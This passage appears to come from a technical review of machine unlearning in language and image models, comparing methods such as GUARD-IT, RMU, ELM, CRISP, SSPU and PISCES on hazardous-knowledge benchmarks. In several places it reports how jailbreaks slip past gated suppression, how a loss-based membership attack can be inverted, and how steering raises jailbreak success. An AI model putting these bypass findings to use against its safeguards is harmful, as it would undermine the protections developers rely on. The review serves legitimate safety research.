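The best reply to this objection comes from an experiment by Turani and colleagues that kept the gate and changed only what happened behind it. Their method, GUARD-IT, doesn't use an SAE. A small separate model converts the user's question into a vector and compares it with clusters of forget-set texts. If the question is similar enough to one or more clusters, GUARD-IT takes the language model's average activation on those clusters and removes the part that points along the average retain-set activation. It rescales what is left to the typical length of an activation, giving a vector v, and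 edits the activation h at one layer:

h′ = (h − αv) · ‖h‖ / ‖h − αv‖

The last factor restores the activation's original length, so the edit changes only its direction. For the comparison, Turani and colleagues replaced this step with an instruction to refuse, added to the prompt whenever the same gate flagged a question.

In a test of removing two authors from Llama-3.2-1B, GUARD-IT reached a forgetting score of 0.68, compared with 0.13 for the refusal instruction and 0.62 for a model retrained without those authors. The score depends largely on the probability the model assigns to the true answers. Turani and colleagues also tested statistically whether each version differed from the retrained model, counting a p-value above 0.05 as indistinguishable. GUARD-IT passed with a p-value of 0.77, while the refusal instruction failed with 0.003. An edit behind a gate can therefore make the model's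 answers resemble those of a model that never saw the data, which this kind of refusal doesn't do. With ten authors, however, GUARD-IT also failed, with a p-value of 0.0014.

The refusal instruction was a weak baseline. The model's responses still overlapped heavily with the true answers, at 0.80 on a scale from 0 to 1, so it evidently answered many questions it had been told to refuse. A filter that withheld the question from the model would have revealed nothing. The filter would still fail the statistical test, but a user who sees only the final text can't observe the probabilities that test depends on.

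GUARD-IT's resemblance to a retrained model has limits as well. Turani and colleagues tested five attacks that use the model's loss to infer whether a text was in its training data, scored on a measure where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Four of the five scored about 1.00 on the original model and 0.25 with GUARD-IT. A score below chance means the attacks usually ranked forgotten texts as less likely to be training data than texts the model was never trained on. An attacker who knows this can reverse the ranking and score 0.75.

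A gated clamp also has the same main weakness as a filter, because any input the gate fails to flag reaches an unmodified model. When Turani and colleagues wrapped questions in seven common kinds of jailbreak, the share that the gate flagged fell from 86% to 74%. *Model Unlearning via Sparse Autoencoder Subspace Guided Projections* (2025) reports that when SAE steering is applied only at inference time, jailbreaks can bring out the suppressed knowledge.

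The objection mostly succeeds for hazardous knowledge. Resembling a retrained model matters for data-protection requests, but a company trying to keep virology knowledge from an attacker mainly needs a good detector, and an SAE may not be the best one. On TOFU, a gate that matched words worked as well as GUARD-IT's learned gate, and SAEs detected concepts poorly in AxBench. Virology is harder to recognise from vocabulary than a list of names, so an SAE might do better there, but Muhamed and colleagues did not compare DSG's gate with an ordinary text classifier.

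### Detecting and editing in image generators

Research on image generators separates detection from editing more clearly. A diffusion model makes a picture by removing noise in steps, and at each step it holds an activation for every patch. *Look But Don't Touch with Sparse Autoencoders for Unlearning in Diffusion Models* (Cassano, Renzulli and colleagues, 2026) examines four ways of using SAEs to stop such models from drawing particular objects. All four detect the patches where the object's features are active and then push those features, or their directions, to negative values.

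The detection worked well, but the edits often damaged the images. A vision-language model used as a judge found visible flaws, such as grey blobs, in 57% of images edited with SAeUron, one of the four methods, compared with 2% of images from the unmodified generator. At a typical strength, about 28% of the edited activation values fell outside the normal range.

Cassano and colleagues then kept each method's detector but replaced its edit. Wherever the detector found the object, they copied in the activation of a random patch from the same picture that didn't contain the object. The table shows how often this removed the object and how often the result had visible flaws.

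| Method | Object removed, original edit | Object removed, patch copied | Flaws, original edit | Flaws, patch copied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAeUron | 87.2% | 85.4% | 57.0% | 16.3% |
| SAEmnesia | 94.7% | 91.4% | 49.8% | 15.5% |
| G-SAE | 78.1% | 94.0% | 43.1% | 22.5% |
| SAE on SDXL Turbo | 13.9% | 14.4% | 61.0% | 8.0% |

For the first three methods, copying patches removed objects about as well or better and caused far fewer flaws. On SDXL Turbo, neither edit removed the object reliably. People agreed with the automatic judge about which pictures looked better. When 26 people compared SAEmnesia's pictures with the patched versions, they preferred the patched version in 885 of the 927 judgments that weren't ties. Copying barely changed the rate of flaws for dogs, though, and didn't change it at all for humans.

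The detectors were also less precise than these results suggest. When Cassano and colleagues replaced only the patches that SAeUron's features had flagged, they removed the object 49% of the time. Replacing the neighbouring patches too raised this to 85%, because information about an object spreads beyond its outline.

DSG's clamp is the same kind of edit, and it sets features to values that no SAE feature takes on ordinary text. Copying is harder in a language model because one word can't replace another as easily as one patch of background can replace another. GUARD-IT is a partial equivalent, since it keeps each activation at its normal length. On the Llama models, it lowered an automatic score for readable text by 0.06 to 0.10 on a scale from 0 to 1.

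## Writing the suppression into the weights

A run-time clamp can protect a hosted model but not one whose weights are public, because anyone who downloads the weights can run the model without the clamp. To protect a public model, developers need a persistent edit, a change to the weights that every copy carries.

Persistent edits can help with hosted models too. Some companies let customers fine-tune a hosted model, and a customer could train away its refusals. Li and colleagues argue that a company can unlearn hazardous knowledge immediately before serving a model, and give approved researchers access to the unedited version. With public weights, everyone gets the same model and can train it further. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their method, RMU, doesn't address that threat.

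### Scrambling activations with RMU

RMU doesn't use an SAE. It fine-tunes the model with two losses, both measured on the activations at one layer:

L_forget = average over forget-set tokens of ‖h(t) − c·u‖²

L_retain = average over retain-set tokens of ‖h(t) − h₀(t)‖²

L = L_forget + α · L_retain

Here h(t) is the activation in the model being trained, and h₀(t) is the activation in a frozen copy of the original. The vector u is a random unit vector that stays fixed throughout training. The constant c sets the target vector's length, and α sets how much the second loss counts. Training pulls every activation on forget-set text towards the same long vector, regardless of content, while keeping activations on retain-set text close to their original values. Li and colleagues' experiments suggested that the length matters because later layers process unusually long activations poorly. They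 update only three layers, ending with the one where they measure the loss.

RMU also works on larger models than the 7-billion-parameter Zephyr. On Yi-34B, WMDP-Bio accuracy fell from 75.3% to 30.7% and MMLU accuracy from 72.6% to 70.6%. On Mixtral-8x7B, the two scores fell from 74.8% to 34.0% and from 68.2% to 67.1%. Li and colleagues also tested Zephyr-7B on 122 biology questions they had judged too sensitive to publish. Its accuracy on these was similar to its WMDP-Bio accuracy, both before and after RMU. This supports their assumption that unlearning the benchmark's subject matter also removes knowledge more dangerous than what the benchmark tests, although chance alone could move a score on 122 questions by about eight points.

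The side effects come partly from the choice of retain set. Li and colleagues collected harmless biology papers to use as the retain set but found that RMU worked better with general Wikipedia text, because training on a retain set close to the forget set tends to restore the removed knowledge. With Wikipedia text, nothing in the training specifically preserves introductory virology. A sentence about how viruses replicate resembles the forget set much more than it resembles Wikipedia, so its activations are likely to move towards c·u as well.

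The resulting text can be garbled even when the prompt is harmless. *Erasing Conceptual Knowledge from Language Models* (Gandikota, Feucht and colleagues, 2024) used a separate language model to measure the perplexity of text that models wrote about the forgotten subjects. After RMU, perplexity rose from 6.0 to 24.8 for Zephyr-7B. It fell from 9.1 to 4.1 for Llama3-8B, but repetitive text can also have low perplexity because it is easy to predict. In an example from Ashuach and colleagues, Gemma-2-2B continued a sentence about carcinogens by listing tobacco smoke, asbestos and radiation, and then repeated the list.

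Gandikota and colleagues' own method, ELM, gives the model something to write instead. It trains the model to match a modified version of its original predictions:

P_new(x) ∝ P(x) · [P(x | novice) / P(x | expert)]^η

P(x) is the original probability of x as the next token. The other two probabilities are for the same token when the text begins by describing the author as a novice or an expert in bioweapons. If a token is twice as likely with the expert description as with the novice one, setting η to 1 halves its weight, and larger values reduce it further.

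On Llama3-8B-Instruct, ELM lowered WMDP-Bio accuracy from 71.3% to 32.2%, while RMU lowered it only to 46.2% and hurt MMLU scores more. But Ashuach and colleagues found that RMU removed more of the targeted knowledge than ELM did on the closely related Llama-3.1-8B. Their ELM model also responded to a harmless prompt about viral replication with "blah blah blah" and a statement that it wouldn't discuss the subject. Each group's own method performed best in its paper, so uneven tuning probably explains some of the differences.

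### Training a model to suppress chosen features

*Feature-Selective Representation Misdirection for Machine Unlearning* criticises RMU for disturbing activations regardless of which features they contain. CRISP, a method from Ashuach and colleagues, is more selective. It chooses SAE features linked to the forget set, then fine-tunes the model to stop activating them on the texts in that set.

The fine-tuning uses LoRA, so a layer with weight matrix W computes with W plus a small correction BA, and training adjusts only B and A. For a 4,096 by 4,096 W, a rank-8 correction has about 66,000 trainable numbers, compared with 16.8 million in W. A developer would have to merge the correction into W before publishing the model, because users could leave it out if it came as a separate file.

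CRISP combines three losses. The first, for unlearning, is

L_unlearn = average over forget-set tokens and chosen features of [a_i(t) + λ · ā(t)]

where a_i(t) is the activation of chosen feature i on token t, and ā(t) is the average activation of all the SAE's features on that token. The second loss keeps activations on the retain set close to the original model's, as in RMU. The third does the same at the final layer for 20 short, harmless explanations of subjects such as vaccines and the immune system, and is meant to keep the model's writing coherent.

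Since an SAE feature's activation can't go below zero, this training doesn't reward suppressing a feature further once it is inactive. Run-time clamps, by contrast, needed large negative values. CRISP may not need them because it acts on many layers together. In the best setting for Llama-3.1-8B on biology, it chose up to ten features at each of 13 layers, so later layers were less able to restore what earlier ones had lost.

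The λ term makes CRISP less selective because it rewards the model for lowering the activity of every feature on virology text, including features that CRISP didn't choose. In the best biology settings, λ was 40 for Llama and 30 for Gemma. The average ā(t) is small because most features are inactive, so the term's influence is hard to judge from λ alone.

The table shows accuracy on WMDP-Bio and on high-school and college biology questions.

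| Method | Llama-3.1-8B, WMDP-Bio | Llama-3.1-8B, harmless biology | Gemma-2-2B, WMDP-Bio | Gemma-2-2B, harmless biology |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untouched | 68.29% | 76.81% | 55.26% | 55.27% |
| RMU | 34.54% | 67.75% | 27.79% | 48.77% |
| ELM | 41.44% | 62.17% | 27.80% | 40.54% |
| CRISP | 30.93% | 74.13% | 29.67% | 54.45% |

On Llama, CRISP removed the largest share of the hazardous knowledge and did the least damage to harmless biology. On Gemma, RMU and ELM both removed slightly more than CRISP, but the difference was about 12 questions out of roughly 640, which could be chance. The gap in harmless biology was larger. CRISP lowered the score by less than a point, RMU by 6.5 points and ELM by almost 15.

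CRISP's advantage was smaller on other subjects. For cybersecurity on Llama, it lowered accuracy from 40.95% to 29.38%, compared with 30.78% for ELM and 33.70% for RMU. All three methods scored nearly the same on harmless computer science, and Ashuach and colleagues describe the trade-offs as similar. When they had the models forget Harry Potter, CRISP removed more knowledge than RMU on Llama, but RMU got a better overall score because the model treated with it wrote more fluently, while on Gemma CRISP did better.

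The fluency comparison is also somewhat biased towards CRISP. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote CRISP's 20 training explanations and the test prompts, which cover similar subjects, and then graded the results. RMU had no comparable training. Even with this advantage, CRISP left Llama much less fluent than the original model, so it reduced the problem of garbled text but did not solve it.

### Restricting how the weights can change

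*Model Unlearning via Sparse Autoencoder Subspace Guided Projections* introduces SSPU, which keeps RMU's two losses but uses an SAE to choose the target direction and restrict the weight changes. SSPU ranks features with DSG's rule and takes the most active and the least active features on the forget set. Each group's directions span a subspace, which is the set of all weighted sums of those directions. The most active features give the relevant subspace, and the least active give the irrelevant subspace.

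SSPU then makes two changes to RMU:

1. It replaces RMU's target c·u with a random vector of fixed length inside the irrelevant subspace. Training therefore pushes forget-set activations towards directions that have little to do with the subject.
2. It adds a penalty on weight changes outside the relevant subspace,

   L_reg = Σ_p ‖(I − UUᵀ)(p − p₀)‖²

   where p₀ is a weight matrix before training, p is the same matrix now, and the columns of U are perpendicular vectors of length one that span the relevant subspace.

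The edited weights read from the residual stream. If every change stayed inside the relevant subspace, these weights would produce the same output as before for any activation with no component there. This builds some selectivity into the weights, whereas RMU relies on training with the retain set for selectivity.

In practice the restriction is fairly loose. It is a penalty, so it discourages weight changes outside the subspace but doesn't prevent them. The experiments used 1,024 features to build the subspaces, and the residual stream of gemma-2-2b-it has 2,304 dimensions, so the relevant subspace could cover nearly half of them. The irrelevant subspace also may not be perpendicular to the relevant one, because SSPU makes the vectors perpendicular within each group but not between groups.

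The paper tested SSPU on gemma-2-2b-it with the cybersecurity questions. TruthfulQA tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, and GSM8K is a set of school mathematics problems.

| Method | WMDP-Cyber | MMLU | TruthfulQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untouched | 37.59% | 56.83% | 49.20% | 43.75% |
| RMU | 27.13% | 56.00% | 47.12% | 39.80% |
| One feature steered, strength −500 | 27.13% | 25.07% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
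| SSPU | 23.91% | 55.55% | 48.47% | 42.08% |

SSPU's WMDP-Cyber score is within the range expected from guessing and RMU's is only just above it, so SSPU had little room to improve on RMU. SSPU kept slightly less of the MMLU score than RMU did but more of the other two scores. Steering a single feature ruined the model, but that version added a large vector at every token without a gate, and DSG had already shown that run-time suppression can do much better. SSPU's results cover one small model with little cybersecurity knowledge to begin with, and don't show how the method would handle biology.

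### Editing the weights without training

Gur-Arieh, Suslik and colleagues (2025), in *Precise In-Parameter Concept Erasure in Large Language Models*, skip fine-tuning altogether. Their method, PISCES, edits the feed-forward block, a part of each transformer layer that earlier research linked to the recall of facts. The block's output is a weighted sum:

output = Σ_i a_i v_i

The numbers a_i depend on the input, but the vectors v_i are rows of a weight matrix and stay the same for every input. Since the output is made of these vectors, an SAE trained on the block's outputs can also break each v_i down into features. PISCES then works as follows:

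1. For each SAE feature, compute which tokens its direction makes more or less likely, and keep the features whose tokens clearly match the concept. A person checks the final list.
2. Run the SAE's encoder on every v_i to see how much of each chosen feature it contains.
3. Select the vectors in which a chosen feature is at least a fraction τ of its highest value in any v_i.
4. In those vectors, set the feature to −μ times that highest value, rebuild the vector with the decoder, and put it back in the weight matrix.

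For example, if a feature's highest value is 10, τ is 0.3 and μ is 2, the feature's value is set to −20 in every vector where it is at least 3. The model then applies the change in proportion to a_i, so the edit has no effect on inputs where a_i is zero, whereas a clamp makes the same large change wherever it is triggered. But a vector usually carries several concepts, so the edit can also affect unrelated text that activates the same vector. Rebuilding a vector also loses the SAE's reconstruction error, so Gur-Arieh and colleagues edit only the vectors that most strongly contain the concept.

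They tested PISCES on 11 concepts, including Harry Potter, guns, golf and uranium, but not on WMDP. The models answered open questions, and another language model marked the answers. The table gives accuracy as a percentage of the original model's accuracy. For Harry Potter, neighbouring subjects include *The Lord of the Rings*.

| Model and method | Target concept | Neighbouring subjects | MMLU |
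|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2b-it, RMU | 21.8 | 77.2 | 92.3 |
| Gemma-2-2b-it, ELM | 15.0 | 53.9 | 89.3 |
| Gemma-2-2b-it, PISCES | 14.3 | 84.1 | 97.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, RMU | 8.3 | 86.7 | 99.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, ELM | 21.2 | 71.1 | 98.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, PISCES | 7.7 | 87.6 | 99.4 |

PISCES was clearly better than RMU on Gemma. On Llama the two were practically tied, with differences well inside the margins of error. PISCES used about a sixth of RMU's computation on Gemma and a tenth on Llama, not counting SAE training.

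Success depended on whether the SAE had good features for the concept. On Gemma, the better the chosen features matched a concept, the less information the model could produce about it afterwards (a correlation of −0.72 across the 11 concepts). Suppression worked well for golf and baseball, which had clear features, but less well for uranium, which didn't. That is discouraging for safety, because uranium is probably closer than golf to the technical subjects that developers would want to remove.

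PISCES may also be unsuited to WMDP, which is a multiple-choice benchmark. *Don't Forget Your Embeddings* (Suslik, Shafran and Geva, 2026) left PISCES out of its main comparison because the method did poorly on multiple-choice questions. Two of the three researchers had helped develop PISCES, and the paper describes it as suppressing what a model writes. This fits the way PISCES selects features, which is by the words they promote. Those words matter less when the answer is a single letter.

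### How the three methods compare

| | CRISP | SSPU | PISCES |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it edits | Layers 3–9, through LoRA | Feed-forward input weights in layers 1–3 | Feed-forward output vectors |
| Training | Fine-tuning with three losses | Fine-tuning with RMU's losses and a penalty | None |
| What the SAE provides | Features to suppress | A target direction and limits on weight changes | A breakdown of the weights into features |
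| Texts needed | Forget set, retain set and 20 explanations | Forget set and retain set | None for the edit itself |
| Models | Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3.1-8B | gemma-2-2b-it | Gemma-2-2b-it, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct |
| Main test | WMDP biology and cybersecurity, multiple choice | WMDP cybersecurity, multiple choice | 11 everyday concepts, written answers |

The papers don't test the three methods against one another, but each compares its method with RMU. All three matched or beat RMU on most measures, but the gains were often small, and RMU doesn't need an SAE. Only CRISP has results on hazardous biology.

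### Later tests and larger models

Suslik and colleagues, who had no part in developing CRISP, tested it and RMU on 18 concepts, including Harry Potter, the Second World War and cannabis. They also introduced EMBER, which edits the embeddings, the table of vectors where the model looks up each token before the first layer. The other methods leave the embeddings unchanged. EMBER uses a form of matrix factorisation, instead of an SAE, to split the embeddings into shared directions. It then finds the directions specific to the concept and subtracts them from the embeddings that contain them.

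The table shows accuracy averaged over the concepts. The last column covers questions about neighbouring subjects that the models answered in their own words.

| Model and method | Target, multiple choice | Neighbouring, multiple choice | Neighbouring, written |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B-it, untouched | 73.3% | 89.2% | 81.9% |
| RMU | 43.4% | 72.4% | 46.0% |
| CRISP | 32.9% | 70.9% | 41.9% |
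| CRISP with EMBER | 29.2% | 82.0% | 69.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, untouched | 84.4% | 92.4% | 79.3% |
| RMU | 22.8% | 78.0% | 44.9% |
| CRISP | 36.9% | 76.6% | 43.4% |
| CRISP with EMBER | 26.9% | 79.2% | 56.0% |

This time RMU made Llama forget much more than CRISP did, and preserved slightly more knowledge of neighbouring subjects. CRISP caused more forgetting only in Gemma. CRISP's precision in the biology experiment may therefore have depended on the retain set. Ashuach and colleagues used harmless biology abstracts, which show the model what to keep, while Suslik and colleagues used general Wikipedia sentences.

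After CRISP, Gemma's accuracy on neighbouring subjects fell by about 18 points on multiple-choice questions and by 40 when it had to write the answer. The harmless-biology scores in Ashuach and colleagues' paper are also multiple-choice, so they may understate how much the models lost.

Adding EMBER recovered a good deal of this knowledge, especially on Gemma. It changed the embeddings of at most 0.14% of the vocabulary for any concept. To test whether the direction of the edit mattered, Suslik and colleagues added random noise to the same tokens, scaled to EMBER's edits. On Llama, EMBER alone lowered accuracy on the target concepts from 84.4% to 45.8%, but the noise lowered it only to 76.9%. The directions EMBER removes evidently carry information about the concept. It isn't clear how well EMBER would transfer to virology, which shares much of its vocabulary with ordinary medicine. Suslik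 and colleagues warn that editing English tokens wouldn't suppress a concept in other languages.

Other recent proposals do without SAEs as well. *Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning for Dual-Use Concepts in Large Language Models* (2026) includes an edit that needs no training:

W′ = W − W P_f P_⊥

P_⊥ removes any part of an activation that lies inside a protected "boundary" subspace, and P_f then keeps only the part along the main directions of hazardous text. An activation wholly in the protected subspace therefore produces the same output as before. The method finds the hazardous directions without first subtracting the average activation, so the strongest directions may reflect what all text has in common. If so, a good result would depend on the protected subspace covering these directions.

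*Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) describes a more drastic method for mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only some of their components, called experts. The method moves hazardous knowledge into particular experts, which developers can then remove. A drawback of edits such as RMU, according to the paper, is that they change weights the model also needs for its general abilities.

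The SAE-based results come from small models. CRISP and PISCES were tested on models with up to 8 billion parameters, and SSPU on one with about 2 billion. Ashuach and colleagues and Gur-Arieh and colleagues both chose models that already had suitable SAEs, so a developer working with a larger model might first have to train SAEs for many of its layers.

ELM doesn't have this requirement, and Gandikota and colleagues tested it on much larger models. It lowered WMDP-Bio accuracy from 82.4% to 32.1% on Llama3-70B and from 82.7% to 32.7% on Qwen2.5-32B, where MMLU accuracy also fell from 80.8% to 78.8%. They didn't use the extra loss term that keeps smaller models fluent in either case. Gandikota and colleagues suggest that larger models are better at telling expert text from novice text. If so, the garbled writing that CRISP was designed to prevent may be less of a problem in larger models,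 even without an SAE.

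## Why suppressing one capability damages others

Nearly every method so far has also damaged capabilities that developers wanted to keep. This damage has three causes. One feature may serve several concepts, so suppressing it to remove one harms the others. Harmful and useful knowledge may overlap. The intervention may also disturb the model regardless of which feature it targets, because the clamp is large or the SAE reconstructs activations imperfectly. A better SAE might give each concept its own feature, and a gentler edit might disturb the model less, but neither would help where the same knowledge is both harmful and useful.

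### Features that serve several concepts

Superposition makes it likely that some concepts share features. SAE training can add to this sharing because it encourages the SAE to use few features at a time, and one feature can represent two concepts that often occur together. *Disentangled Sparse Representations for Concept-Separated Diffusion Unlearning* (2026) describes how suppressing one concept's features in an image generator can also damage other concepts that rely on them. A possible example in a language model is the feature CRISP suppressed that represented both flowers and viral replication.

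Even if every feature stood for a single concept, their directions would still overlap. The usual measure of overlap is the cosine of the angle between two directions, which is 1 if they are the same and 0 if they are at right angles. In *Look Before You Steer*, Khan, Channawar and colleagues (2026) measured it for 100 features at layer 20 of Gemma-2-2B-it, chosen for their link to refusal. The average cosine between a feature and its closest neighbour was 0.39 in an SAE with 16,000 features and 0.55 in one with 65,000, which has to fit more directions into the same space. This greater overlap is a drawback of larger SAEs, although Hatua and colleagues found them to be more selective in most of their models.

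### The geometric limit for two directions

Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri (2026), in *Hidden, Not Deleted*, derive what such overlap means for linear edits, which apply the same matrix to every activation. Let v be the direction to remove and u the direction to keep, both of length one, with cosine ρ = u·v. The simplest edit takes away whatever part of an activation h lies along v:

Ph = h − (v·h) v

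Applied to u, this gives u − ρv, whose squared length is

‖u − ρv‖² = 1 − 2ρ² + ρ² = 1 − ρ²

The useful direction therefore loses a share ρ² of its squared length. A different linear edit can avoid this loss. Suppose it satisfies Pu = u and Pv = 0, so that it keeps u intact and removes v completely. Split u into a part along v and a part at right angles to it:

u = ρv + √(1 − ρ²) s

where s has length one and is perpendicular to v. Now apply P to both sides. The left side stays u and the term in v vanishes, which leaves

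Ps = u / √(1 − ρ²)

Since s has length one and Ps has length (1 − ρ²)^(−1/2), the edit amplifies at least one input by that factor. Only u's component along s distinguishes u from v. When the two directions are close, this component is small, and the edit has to amplify it to restore u to full length. The edit also amplifies anything else that lies along s, such as another feature or noise.

| Cosine ρ | Squared length of u left after projection | Smallest possible amplification if u is kept |
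|---|---|---|
| 0.39 | 0.85 | 1.09 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.15 |
| 0.9 | 0.19 | 2.29 |
| 0.99 | 0.02 | 7.09 |
| ±1 | 0 | Impossible |

At ±1 the two directions lie on the same line, so a linear edit that removes one removes both. Partial solutions face a similar trade-off. If the edit changes u by at most δ, leaves at most ε of v, and amplifies nothing by more than K, then

δ + |ρ|ε ≥ 1 − K√(1 − ρ²)

With ρ = 0.9 and no amplification (K = 1), removing v completely changes u by at least 56% of its length.

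At the cosines Khan and colleagues measured, removing a feature's direction would take away only about 15% of a typical closest neighbour's squared length in the smaller SAE and 30% in the larger one. But unlearning methods that clamp features do much more than remove a direction. For example, a clamp that shifts the activation by 30 would lower the reading along a neighbour with a cosine of 0.39 by about 12, more than enough to cancel a neighbour active at 10. The 50 closest neighbours in the smaller SAE had an average cosine of 0.19, so the same clamp would lower the readings along them by about 6 on average.

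Samanta and colleagues call the limit elementary. It doesn't cover nonlinear edits or edits that depend on the input, which they show with a tiny network that compresses 16 features into four numbers. They gave two of the features exactly opposite directions. Removing the line that the two shared raised the network's error from 0.020 to 0.046 on the feature it should have kept. Retraining only the output step silenced the unwanted feature without changing the error on the other, because that step discards negative values and can therefore separate the two by sign. The network still held the silenced information. A gated clamp also avoids the limit, because it leaves unflagged inputs unchanged. The limit concerns the lengths of directions and doesn't predict how many questions a model will get wrong.

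### Damage from the intervention itself

A good measurement of how steering one feature affects unrelated abilities comes from *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders* (O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues, 2024), which amplified features to make Phi-3 Mini, a small open model from Microsoft, refuse more dangerous requests. The researchers recorded which features of a layer 6 SAE were active while the model refused one such request, then amplified each in turn on a sample of 250 prompts. Feature 22373 raised refusals the most, so they held it at a fixed value of 10 or 12.

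The table shows how often the model refused unsafe and safe prompts from WildGuard, which includes many disguised requests, and how accurately it answered MMLU and GSM8K questions. In the last row, a separate classifier turned the steering on only for prompts it flagged as unsafe.

| Phi-3 Mini | Unsafe prompts refused | Safe prompts refused | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untouched | 58.33% | 6.03% | 68.80% | 82.50% |
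| Feature held at 10 | 90.65% | 40.63% | 58.62% | 69.98% |
| Feature held at 12 | 96.02% | 68.36% | 35.98% | 35.56% |
| Held at 12 on flagged prompts only | 85.90% | 9.10% | 66.19% | 84.69% |

Holding the feature at 12 also cut the average success rate of an attack that builds up to a harmful request over several turns, from 56% to 33%. But the final increase in strength, from 10 to 12, raised the refusal rate on unsafe prompts by only five points while lowering the MMLU score by 23 points.

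O'Brien and colleagues found that the model lost accuracy on the benchmarks because it gave more wrong answers, not because it refused more often. It chose option C on MMLU far more often than before, and its accuracy fell in every broad category, including mathematics. The SAE's reconstruction error can explain little of the drop. With the SAE attached and nothing amplified, the model scored 66.46% on MMLU and 85.67% on GSM8K, slightly better than the original model on GSM8K.

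Amplifying a feature unrelated to refusal, one for Western philosophy, did as much damage as amplifying a refusal feature, or more, on some benchmarks. It also led the model to credit the computer scientist Alan Turing with creating the Teenage Mutant Ninja Turtles. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, amplifying a refusal feature raised refusals of unsafe WildGuard prompts from 60% to 80% and lowered MMLU accuracy from 68% to 59%. The common factor is strong steering along one direction, and weaker steering did much less harm. Holding two refusal features at a value of only 4 in Phi-3 Mini cut the success rate of one automated jailbreak from 54% to 13% and lowered MMLU accuracy by three points.

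These numbers probably overstate the side effects of a well-designed unlearning clamp, because the feature was amplified all the time. Most of the damage disappeared in the version with a classifier, as it did with DSG's gate, though the edit was no more precise.

### Predicting and reducing side effects

O'Brien and colleagues could not explain why one feature mattered so much to unrelated tasks. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering*, offer a partial explanation. They define the damage from changing an activation h to h′ as the average squared change in its reading along all the directions f that should have stayed the same:

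E[(f·(h′ − h))²]

Features cluster, so a push towards a crowded region disturbs many more of them than an equally long push elsewhere. Which directions are damaging can be estimated from the model's activations on a sample of text. For Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, the correlation between this damage and accuracy was stronger than −0.9 on each of six benchmarks. Stronger steering probably both raises the damage and lowers accuracy, so the correlation alone doesn't prove that the damage causes the drop in accuracy.

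Using the measure to choose an edit provides better support. On Gemma-2-9B-it, adding a steering vector strongly enough to succeed 30–40% of the time reduced the model's performance by 10–20%. Nguyen and colleagues instead search for the least damaging activation that keeps the original length and has the required alignment with the target direction. At equal steering success, this improved accuracy by up to 20% over adding the vector. They haven't applied it to hazardous knowledge, but DSG's very large clamp seems an obvious place to try it.

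It would be easier to avoid features with many side effects from the start. Duan (2026), in *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*, steered 300 features in each of four models and counted how many features in a later layer changed. The best single predictor of this count in GPT-2-small was crowding among neighbouring directions, with a rank correlation of 0.47. In Llama-3.1-8B, it was how strongly a feature's direction affected the scores of output words. Duan then used several such statistics to pick features in advance. In Llama, features predicted to have few side effects disturbed about 26% fewer other features than those predicted to have many, for the same effect on the output. In Gemma-2-2B, the reduction was only 4%, which is discouraging for unlearning because many unlearning experiments use small Gemma models.

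Geometry therefore only partly predicts side effects. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) cites earlier findings that steering vectors still interfere with each other after researchers make them perpendicular, and that similarity between vectors predicts outcomes poorly. Later layers are nonlinear, so two directions that don't overlap at one layer can still affect the same computation further on. More encouragingly, the results in *Safety Cost of Steering Vectors Is Separable and Reducible* (2026) suggest that the part of a steering vector that weakens a model's safety is geometrically separable from the part that produces the intended behaviour.

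Steering can also make a model less safe. Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026), in *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, found that steering could raise the success rate of jailbreaks by up to 57% or lower it by up to 50%, depending on the behaviour they steered. They attribute this to overlap between the steering vectors and the directions that control refusal. Suppressing virology features might likewise make a model more likely to help with other dangerous requests, and neither WMDP nor MMLU would detect this.

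### Knowledge that overlaps in substance

The remaining cause is the hardest to isolate, because a subject that shares a lot with its neighbours may also differ from other subjects in many ways. Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt (2026), in *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning*, avoided this problem by keeping the subject fixed and varying the model. They trained six language models, each with 254 million parameters, on English Wikipedia. For a share of training that ranged from 0% to 100% across the models, biology articles could update only a small reserved portion of each layer. The larger this share was, the further apart the model's activations on biology and other text became.

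They then made all six models unlearn biology with three methods, and compared them once the loss on biology had risen by 0.4. With RMU and a form of gradient ascent, the model with ordinary training lost about four times as much performance on other subjects as the best-separated models. With a method that pushes the weights away from their starting values, it lost only about 1.3 times as much, a difference within the noise. Wybitul and colleagues acknowledge that the special training may have changed more than the separation, but this is still the most direct evidence that shared structure causes collateral loss.

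The damage was worst in subjects close to biology, such as medicine and chemistry, which the unlearning methods were not set up to protect. Better separation also reduced this damage for two of the methods, but the results for RMU were unclear. For a model that already exists, the equivalent remedy is to choose a retain set that matches the knowledge to be protected. Ashuach and colleagues did this with CRISP, which kept most of Llama's accuracy on harmless biology.

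Many tests miss this problem because their forget and retain sets have little in common. *BLUR* (2025) puts a question about forgotten material and an unrelated question about retained material into one prompt. Unlearned models gave much less of the retained knowledge this way than when asked for it separately. Some questions naturally involve both kinds of material. *Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) gives the example of Botox, which treats migraines but is also a toxin that someone could use as a weapon.

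### When only the purpose differs

The hardest cases are pairs of tasks that use the same knowledge for opposite purposes. Modelling a vaccine candidate and making a virus more transmissible both require understanding how the virus works. Checking that a patch fixes a software flaw and exploiting the flaw both require knowing what triggers it. Probably no feature could separate such pairs.

One reason for optimism is that a request's purpose is often clear from the request itself. *Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning for Dual-Use Concepts in Large Language Models* argues that paired harmful and harmless requests look alike in a model's early and middle layers and diverge mainly in the deeper ones. One version of its method trains the model on hazardous text but blocks any change to how the edited layers respond along the main directions of matched harmless questions. In Qwen3.5-4B, those directions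 took up a small enough part of the space that the model could still forget hazardous material. Its compliance with hazardous requests fell from 22.5% to 3.9%, and its accuracy on the matched harmless questions stayed at 100%. In Gemma-3-4B, with the same protection, compliance fell only from 30.6% to 23.3%.

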